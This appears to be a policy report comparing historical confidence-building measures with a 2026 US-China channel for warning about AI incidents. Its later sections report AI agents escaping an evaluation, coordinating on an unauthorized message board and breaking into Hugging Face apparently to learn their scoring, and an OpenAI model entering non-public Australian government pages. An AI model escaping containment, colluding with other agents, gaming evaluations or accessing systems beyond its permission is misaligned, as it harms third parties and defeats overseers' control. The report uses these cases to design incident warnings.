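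That leaves rivals to rely mostly on staff disclosures and spying. Hospitals or the company might later run into the same fault, but this would not show that the ministry had known about it. A government that hides such a failure therefore runs a fairly small risk of exposure, so a treaty's duty to report military failures would depend on its goodwill nearly as much as an unverified confidence-building measure does.

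## Whether voluntary measures hold in a crisis

Goodwill between governments is usually scarcest in a crisis. Governments have promised to warn, notify and consult one another since the Cold War, so there is a long record of how they acted when relations worsened.

It is harder to tell whether the promises made a difference. States tend to sign CBMs when both sides already want calmer relations, so if dangerous incidents then become rarer, the calmer relations may be the cause. The strongest evidence comes from tense periods in which a government still changed its behaviour after a complaint or request.

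### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a fast, reliable teletype link between heads of government. It opened on 30 August 1963. The agreement did not require either side to use the link in a crisis or to tell the truth on it.

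Both sides have kept this modest promise. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that the line has operated continuously and that the two governments have added satellite links, fax and email. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, they exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to assure Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel.

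Nobody used the Moscow-Washington hotline in the weeks before the Six-Day War of 1967, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting. Near the end of the war, Kosygin used it to threaten military action and warn of a "grave catastrophe", and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Henry Kissinger later wrote that he had sent a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line for his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

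The hotline therefore worked reliably, but there is little sign that it made either side more restrained. Even the 1967 war ended partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The two governments set up the line after nearly going to war, so friendlier relations cannot explain why they did it. But that scare gave both of them a reason to be careful with or without the line.

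### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships regularly bumped one another, and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several low passes near the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, each navy promised to keep its ships clear of the other's formations, stop simulating attacks and give notice of dangerous activities. Officers from both navies would meet every year to review complaints.

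Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), which takes the figures from an article by a retired American admiral. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

The agreement probably doesn't account for all of that fall. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that incidents had already declined markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before the Soviet Union agreed to talks. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. Incidents could evidently decline without an agreement, and some of the later decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

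Redden and Saunders give three reasons the two countries signed. Both feared that a collision could escalate, perhaps to nuclear war. Both now had spy ships and aircraft that the other side could harass. Relations were also improving. Any of these could have made captains more careful even without a signed agreement.

The better evidence that the agreement itself mattered comes from the period after relations collapsed. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight violations, most of them around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow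 in May, though it declined the usual lavish entertainment.

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its ships then hampered the American and Japanese recovery effort. The United States protested under the agreement. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American commander in the Pacific recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said they did. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, also said that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at annual meetings. After a Soviet complaint, the Americans had also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers.

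These accounts come from American officials who valued the agreement. They are still stronger evidence than the fall from 100 to 40, because they describe specific complaints and the specific changes that followed, at a time when relations were terrible.

The Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) did not end dangerous encounters. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, though according to a review published by Air University, the agreement's high-seas rules did not clearly apply in those waters. In April 2016 a Russian jet passed an estimated 30 feet from the USS *Donald Cook*. Two months later the two countries reaffirmed the agreement (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief*, 2016). Their navies were still holding consultations under it in Moscow in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations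 in Moscow*, 2021).

### Notice of military exercises in Europe

The Vienna Document asks more of states than the hotline or the naval agreement. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange data on their forces every year, give notice of large exercises and accept a few inspections. The commitments are politically but not legally binding. Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) sets out the thresholds, any one of which is enough to create the duty:

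| Forces taking part | Give notice | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Large artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

States need not give advance notice of "snap" exercises, which begin without warning to the troops involved. Russia has held many of these since 2013, some with a reported 150,000 troops, according to NATO (2017). NATO also compared the numbers Russia announced for its main annual exercises with outside estimates:

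| Exercise | Announced troops | Estimated troops |
|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 (west) | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 (east) | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 (south) | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 (west) | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

NATO is not a neutral source, and Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the 2017 exercise was almost certainly smaller than the 100,000 troops Western commentators first claimed. But Russia's own figures are suspicious even without NATO's claims. From 2008 to 2017, Russia announced fewer than 13,000 troops for each of its six annual exercises in the west and south, where the Vienna Document applies. It announced 95,000 and 100,000 for two of its four exercises in the centre and east, where, according to NATO, the document does not apply. The document's thresholds seem to have changed how Russia divided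 and reported its exercises more than how large it made them.

The document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in April 2021, Ukraine called a meeting under this procedure. Russia reportedly stayed away, but it allowed a Swiss inspection in May. Russia was less cooperative the following winter, according to Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*. In January 2022 it refused a Latvian inspection, reportedly because of Covid-19. Ukraine asked for an explanation on 11 February, and Russia missed the deadline. According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Russia then told Ukraine that it was conducting no significant activity that required notice. It skipped the meetings that followed.

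By then Russia had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine. It attacked on 24 February, partly from Belarus. Ten days earlier, Belarus and Ukraine had agreed to let each other observe their exercises. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. This attention had limited value, since other governments could already see the troops in satellite images.

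Russia stopped applying the Vienna Document altogether in March 2022, and in January 2023 it also refused to share its yearly data. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that the refusal was partly a response to the Czech Republic's decision to suspend its own commitments towards Russia. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, had argued in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. Yet 54 of the 57 states submitted data for 2023, four of them late. *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) says that many states still carry out the inspections and visits.

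The high rate of compliance reflects a selection effect. Most of these states had little reason to fear an attack from one another, so their reports are weak evidence of whether the document restrained anyone. The state whose restraint mattered most exploited gaps in the document for years and then left.

### Yearly declarations about biological research

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about relevant laboratories and research. They hoped to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", but no inspectors check what they submit.

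Participation has improved. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the latter about 60% of the present 189 parties. Another 101 had arrived by mid-August 2025. The report suggests that some governments may not submit declarations because it is unclear what they achieve. Many declarations are also closed to the public, because the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* publishes them only with the state's consent. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the declarations' accuracy is in doubt and that few people analyse them.

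The worst failure of the Biological Weapons Convention's annual declarations came early, when the Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The declarations evidently did not restrain the government they most needed to restrain. A missing declaration is not good evidence of cheating either, since a small health ministry may lack the staff to complete it. The number of states that file annual reports under an AI agreement would therefore be a poor measure of how well the reports work.

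### American and Chinese military lines

The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998 and set up a hotline that April. The maritime agreement provides for regular consultations, much like the Soviet-American one, but Redden and Saunders note that it lacks detailed rules for ships and aircraft.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. China held the American crew for 11 days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year, though officials discussed the collision that September at a special meeting in Guam under the 1998 agreement.

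Better rules might not have prevented the collision, because measures to prevent accidents have little appeal to a government that finds the risk of one useful. China regarded American surveillance near its coast as hostile and illegal, and Redden and Saunders argue that it deliberately made the flights riskier so that the United States would stop them. One Chinese officer told his American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more".

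China has also used military communication channels as leverage. It cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, including the maritime talks, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and China refused. The two presidents did not agree to restore military talks until that November.

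In 1980 American officials saw a violation as a reason to meet, whereas China in 2023 seems to have treated talking as a concession the United States had not earned. A government that sees contact this way is likely to cut it off when the other side most wants to talk.

### Cyber contact directories

Cyberattacks resemble AI failures more closely than naval collisions do, because outsiders often cannot tell what happened or who was responsible. OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016 (Miotto 2025, *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*). Under one of these, each state names a contact for cyber incidents. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of such contacts in May 2024.

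The contact directories should at least save time, since an official who discovers an attack knows whom to call in another country. Organisers can send test messages to check whether the contacts answer. A reply shows that someone is there, but not that their government would admit to an attack or help to stop one. There is little public evidence of how rivals have used the directories in a serious case.

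The United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. By then hackers had already stolen and leaked emails from the Democratic Party. The warning got through, but the hotline was not much help because Russia denied any part in the theft and leaks.

### What the durable measures have in common

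People who study these cases often point to a narrow subject, professional counterparts, regular use and a shared fear of accidents.

| Measure | Narrow subject | Who deals with whom | How often | Both sides fear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | No | Heads of government | Rarely | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Navies | Yearly, plus complaints | Yes |
| Vienna Document | No | Military and arms-control officials | Often | Unequally |
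| Biological declarations | Yes | Varies by country | Yearly | Not central |
| US-China maritime talks | Yes | Militaries | Yearly, with breaks | Unequally |
| Cyber directories | Yes | Diplomats and technical staff | Mostly tests | Unequally |

Only the Incidents at Sea Agreement has all four features. The hotline has survived without most of them, probably because it costs little and commits nobody to anything. Regular use clearly isn't enough, since states submit the biological declarations every year and sent a steady flow of notices under the Vienna Document.

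The shared fear of accidents seems to matter most. When both navies wanted to avoid a collision, the agreement gave officers a way to do so, and the 1983 protest suggests this made a difference. When one side wanted surprise or found the danger useful, as Russia did in 2022 and China apparently did in 2001, the measures did little. CBMs can therefore cause some restraint, but mainly by helping governments do what they already have reason to do.

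The professional relationship between the navies also helped. A former member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart. Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel, who headed the American delegation, told his officers to show no interest in secrets and to be completely honest. So each navy had people who wanted the meetings to continue even when there was little political contact between the two countries.

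### How far this carries over to AI

A narrow subject is the easiest feature to copy. The rules Horowitz and Scharre suggested for encounters between autonomous vehicles already have a narrow subject, and Miotto argues for concentrating on military hardware. If a state sends a drone with AI navigation to its border, its neighbour may care more about why the drone is there than about how well the software works. A measure for "AI incidents" in general would be much broader, and officials might lose time in their first crisis arguing about whether it applied.

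A shared fear of accidents should carry over to some AI failures. If two countries use similar models and either model could start copying itself across foreign networks, both have a reason to want warnings. A country has less reason to warn a rival about a flaw in its own air-defence software that the rival could exploit. Redden and Saunders also stress that the Soviet Union became interested in rules once its own spy ships were as exposed as American ones. A country that is behind in AI may see little benefit in rules that mostly protect the leader's systems.

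Finding professional counterparts is harder, because many of the people who understand advanced AI work for companies. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the private sector's lead also makes it difficult to judge how advanced a state's technology is. According to Pedrozo, fisheries and oceanographic agencies carried out most Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, so an agreement between navies would not have covered it. An AI agreement between defence ministries could likewise miss a failure inside a company. Government institutes that test AI models could serve as the counterparts if companies promptly told them about failures.

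Regular meetings are easy to arrange, but officials would have less to discuss about AI failures than American and Soviet officers had when they met about near-collisions. Both sides had been present at those incidents, so they could argue about blame without giving away secrets. An AI failure is often visible only to the organisation that runs the system, so raising it at a meeting would reveal it. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to disclose the limits or biases of their military software, especially to adversaries. They could begin with old faults they have already repaired, which would at least let officials practise sharing reports and learn whether the other side's were useful.

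Speed is the most serious difference. The twenty hotline messages of 1967 were useful in a war that lasted six days. An AI system that attacks computer networks could do most of its damage in minutes, before the right official hears about it. The naval agreement is the better model because a captain who met a Soviet ship already knew which signals to use and how far away to stay, and did not have to telephone anyone. For AI, governments could write their first warning message in advance and let a duty officer send it without waiting for a minister. They could also agree beforehand which systems each side would disconnect while it investigated, though a military would be reluctant to disconnect anything during a crisis.

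## The US-China channel for AI incidents and what should trigger a warning

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither country has published what should trigger a warning, so an official who learned of a dangerous failure would have no agreed way to tell whether to warn the other country.

### How the two governments reached an agreement

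In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They did not define control or provide any way to check it, and the promise covered the decision to launch but not the software used to detect an attack. American and Chinese officials had held a dialogue on AI in Geneva that May, but they did not hold a second round.

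The incident channel came out of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The talks left out export controls on AI chips, the issue China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

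*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Attaching AI to the trade talks brings senior officials and regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt the AI dialogue. China has previously cut off military talks over unrelated disputes.

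Donald Trump was rejecting limits on AI that same week. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The White House announced the dialogue and the channel late the next day, 25 September, and China confirmed them on 26 September. This supports the view that governments will share information before they accept limits. The agreement gave Trump little to object to, though, because its published text does not require either side to send any warning.

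### What the two texts contain

Each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and each has only a few sentences on AI.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | Already established | Agreed on |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
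| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed on, for "SI incidents" | Agreed on, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference matters only if the two names mean different things, and many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who adopted that meaning could say that a fault in air-defence software was not an "SI incident", although the Chinese text would clearly cover it. Trump's usage favours the broad meaning, but a definition would have settled the matter.

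The summit's results cover military communications separately. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and improving crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an army's AI system failed, officials might disagree about whether to send the warning through the military channel or the AI one.

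### What Bessent added

The fullest official account of the channel comes from the US side. In prepared remarks in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents.

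Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on several subjects, including "super intelligence", a term it uses only when reporting his words. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions. However, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, and that plan could later include the channel.

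BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The content of those guardrails remains unclear. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

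Bessent then reported a much larger commitment, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes three different descriptions of the agreement from him. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

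The difference matters for weapons already in use. If a drone boat fired on a single patrol vessel without a human deciding to, that would break the first version but perhaps not the other two. The word "involved" is also weak, since an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

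Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Lima promise was narrower, but both governments published it. Unless China confirms the Shenzhen promise, other governments cannot hold Beijing to it, because they have only an American official's recollection of a conversation.

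### Whether the November exchange took place

Specialists had modest hopes for the next round of talks. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said he wanted the talks to become a regular, structured dialogue, with some way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for the same and thought both goals feasible. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", such as limited information about incidents already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose.

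*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a more demanding agenda. The two sides would agree on which events they must report, how quickly and with what information, and a side that failed to report would face consequences. That would turn a voluntary measure into something close to a treaty duty. The commentary described possible directions for the talks, not an agenda that both governments had accepted.

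There is no public sign that the exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. Officials may have counted the talks around the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, but they have not published any result on incident warnings from those talks.

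The public record therefore leaves most of the channel's design open.

| Question | What officials have said in public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones; in the September proposal, those that amount to national security events |
| What must a warning contain? | Nothing |
| How soon must it arrive? | Bessent expects prompt warnings, with no deadline |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing |
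| What happens after a warning? | Nothing |
| Does it cover military systems? | Nothing |

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, identifies the main disagreement as whether each government may judge for itself that an incident threatens national security. If so, the threshold for a warning would work much like a self-judging exemption.

The same commentary describes a CNN report that shows why covering military systems matters. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report saying that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board, until a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsupported. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and China's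 foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

Huxiu's commentary suggests that the story, published two days before the New York talks, helped produce the channel, but the timing is weak evidence at best and neither government has made the connection. If the report is accurate, an AI error almost caused an armed encounter between the United States and China. Nothing the two countries have published shows whether such an error would trigger a warning. The reported error hurt nobody and happened inside a military headquarters, so a trigger limited to actual harm or to civilian systems would not cover it.

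### How countries warn one another about nuclear accidents

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow did not announce an accident until that evening. Governments then negotiated the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which opened for signature that September and entered into force in October.

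The convention requires a warning when an accident meets three conditions. It must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government therefore cannot wait until someone abroad falls ill. The convention sets no radiation level at which the duty begins, so the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it matters to others.

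Once the trigger applies, the state must notify affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith" of what happened, when and, if appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and steps taken to protect people. It must keep sending updates as the emergency develops. Each party names a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour, and should answer affected countries' questions as far as practicable.

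All this information helps neighbours protect themselves. They need to know which way a radioactive cloud is moving, but not the reactor's design or the purpose of the experiment that went wrong. A government may also mark information as confidential, and other states must respect that.

The security exemption is narrow. The list of facilities covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including the reactor in a naval submarine, but not nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, a state "may notify" other countries of accidents outside the list, so a warning about a damaged warhead is voluntary. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, declared that they would give such warnings.

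This combination suits AI quite well. The mandatory duty could cover a defence ministry's general-purpose model, as it does a naval reactor, while reporting faults in a weapon's targeting software would remain voluntary. The duty would depend on the kind of system and the danger it poses abroad, regardless of who owns it. It would still leave out some failures that neighbouring countries care about a lot, such as missile software that mistakes airliners for targets. An agreement that exempts military uses but requires states to report failures in them would cover those too, though armed forces would be slower to accept it.

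Voluntary warnings about weapons accidents have failed in at least one case. In August 2019, an explosion during a missile test in northern Russia killed at least five people. Local authorities in the nearby city of Severodvinsk recorded a brief rise in radiation, but the defence ministry reported normal levels. Russia's nuclear company acknowledged two days later that the test had involved a radioactive power source. The mandatory duty to warn can also fail. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government has admitted releasing it. Scientists traced the cloud to a likely source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied this.

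Those cases differ from AI failures in two ways. Wind carries evidence of a nuclear accident to other countries' instruments, so a government that hides one risks exposure. A government that hid an AI failure would be much less likely to be found out. A description of an AI fault might also help someone reproduce it, whereas a radiation reading cannot help anyone repeat a nuclear accident.

### Three triggers and the Hugging Face break-in

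The best recent test case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers around the world use to share AI models. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into it during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation scored them.

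If the US-China channel had been open that month and OpenAI had told the American government about the break-in, the channel's trigger for warnings would have determined whether the United States had to warn China.

**Cross-border harm.** OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the first damage was in the United States. If the trigger required actual harm in China, the United States might never have had to send a warning. A trigger worded like the nuclear convention's would require only that the incident could have serious effects there. Chinese developers also use Hugging Face, and an intruder able to alter a model on the platform could put hidden code on the computers of everyone who downloads it. Under that wording, the United States would have had to warn China as soon as it could not rule this out. That might have taken hours or weeks, depending on how well Hugging Face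 could tell from its records what the agents had touched.

The warning could have been short, because China would have needed only the dates, the files and accounts at risk, and signs of intrusion that users could look for on their own machines. The American government could have withheld the name of the model, the contents of the evaluation and how the agents got out. It might also have withheld the fact that the intruders were AI agents, though that would have made the next attack harder to recognise.

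A **loss of control** trigger would have applied earlier. Drafters could define loss of control as a system acting outside its operator's limits and reaching computers it has no permission to use, including during a test. Under that definition, the American government would have had to send a warning once it learned that agents had broken into another company's network, even if no one in China was at risk. A stricter definition that also required the operator to have failed to stop the system might not have applied if OpenAI could switch the agents off.

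This warning would have needed different information: that the agents had left their test environment, whether they were still running, which outside networks they had reached and how others could recognise their traffic. The government could have withheld OpenAI's code and the purpose of the test. It could also have delayed explaining how the agents escaped until engineers had fixed the vulnerability, since a rival laboratory's or a criminal's agents might exploit it too.

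**A capability threshold** would instead depend on what a model can do, so it could trigger a warning without an accident. A government might have to report any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. If OpenAI's earlier tests had already shown this ability, the American notice might have reached Beijing weeks before July. Otherwise, the break-in itself would have been the evidence.

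However, a notice that a powerful model exists would not have alerted Hugging Face or anyone else that the model's agents were loose. The threshold might also have missed the danger. Hundreds of agents joined this attack, and a test of one agent working alone could put a model below the threshold even though many copies, sharing what they learn, could do much more. Governments would also resist this trigger most, because it would reveal offensive abilities that rivals' intelligence services want to know about. They would probably insist on reporting only that a model had crossed the threshold, without its scores or the weaknesses it had found.

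| Trigger | When a warning would have been due | What it would have to contain | What the United States could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm in the other country | Perhaps never | The damage and how to limit it | Everything about the model and the test |
| Possible harm in the other country | When investigators could not rule it out | Files at risk and signs of intrusion | The model, the test and the escape method |
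| Loss of control | When the government learned of the break-in | Networks reached, signs of the agents' traffic, whether they had stopped | The code, the test's purpose and, for a time, the escape method |
| Capability threshold | When tests or the attack showed the ability | That a model had crossed the threshold | Scores, methods and weaknesses found |

A combination of possible harm and loss of control seems best for urgent warnings. Loss of control alone would have required a message even about an intrusion that could not affect China, and possible harm alone would cover ordinary cyberattacks by people who happen to use AI. Drafters could borrow the structure of the nuclear convention:

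> Each Party shall notify the other without delay when it learns that an AI system has acted outside its operator's control and has affected, or may affect, the other's people, networks or forces. A Party may withhold the system's purpose and design. Each Party may also notify the other of incidents involving weapons.

Under this clause, the United States would have had to warn China about the Hugging Face incident as soon as it learned that Chinese users might be at risk. The clause would still not cover the cargo ship case, because people believed a chatbot's wrong answer but the chatbot had not escaped anyone's control. Covering such cases would require a separate duty to report AI errors that bring armed forces close to a clash, and a military that reported one would be admitting how close it had come to a serious mistake.

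A capability threshold fits better in the regular dialogue, where officials could discuss how they test models without the pressure of an urgent reply. Sheehan's suggested topics for technical exchange, such as how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, are also directly relevant to what went wrong in July.

Domestic law would also have to set a deadline for developers to tell their own government about an incident, perhaps 24 hours after discovering it, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to wait. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

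A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. In June 2026, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. This incident crossed a border more clearly than the Hugging Face attack did, yet Australia would get no warning through a US-China channel. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by having states notify every country at risk and an international agency.

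### How a warning can go wrong

Too many warnings could make the channel useless. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting outside their users' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Many were presumably minor, but officials who received ten notices a day would soon stop reading them closely. If one case in a hundred could affect the other country, the combined trigger would have produced about three warnings that month, which a small staff could investigate properly. Lesser cases could go into a monthly summary.

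A single false alarm may do more damage than hundreds of trivial warnings. If an American official told Beijing that escaped agents might be inside China's power grid, Chinese operators might disconnect equipment and their armed forces might prepare for an attack. A correction could come too late or look like a trick. Each warning should therefore state the sender's confidence and evidence, and the sender should have to follow up until it confirms or cancels the alarm. The nuclear convention already includes part of this, since it requires states to keep supplying updates.

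If either government waits for certainty before warning the other, an agent can copy itself to new machines while investigators are still reading logs. It would probably be better to let either government send an early, unconfirmed warning and ask only for closer attention, and to reserve requests to disconnect systems for confirmed cases.

A channel also changes how each government would interpret the other's silence. Today, if Chinese engineers found an American company's agents in their network, the absence of a warning would tell them very little. With a working channel, they might conclude that the attack was deliberate, because an honest government would have called. This gives a government whose company has had an accident a stronger reason to report it. But it also makes a misreading more likely when the government is silent only because the company has not told it yet.

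A government that had deliberately broken into a rival's network could exploit the same reasoning by sending a warning that blames a runaway agent. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worried about the opposite error, in which one side mistakes a technical failure for an attack because the two countries share no criteria for when to notify or how to respond. Agreed criteria would help prevent honest mistakes but would do much less to stop a false claim of an accident, which only evidence can expose.

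Even an honest warning can look like a source of intelligence. The receiving state learns that the sender has a model capable of the reported behaviour, roughly how closely the sender's laboratories watch their systems, and perhaps which defences failed. The sender can also learn from follow-up questions, since a question about a particular kind of server suggests that the other side uses it. Neither state could check the other's promise to use warnings only for safety. A standard form agreed in advance would limit the problem, because officials would fill in the same few fields each time and reveal less through what they chose to add or leave out.

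Defenders need some technical detail quickly. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had first tried to fight off OpenAI's agents with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. The team then turned to an open Chinese model, as Roytburg reports. Signs of an intrusion are useful to any defender and reveal fairly little about the model behind it, so they belong in the first message. The method of escape can come in a later one.

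To make its claim of an accident more believable, the sender could attach a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs to the warning. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. It would reveal nothing about the logs' contents. If the other side later doubted the claim, the sender could show selected logs to an expert both sides accept, who could confirm that nobody had altered them since the warning. The other side could still suspect that the sender had forged the logs before sending the warning.
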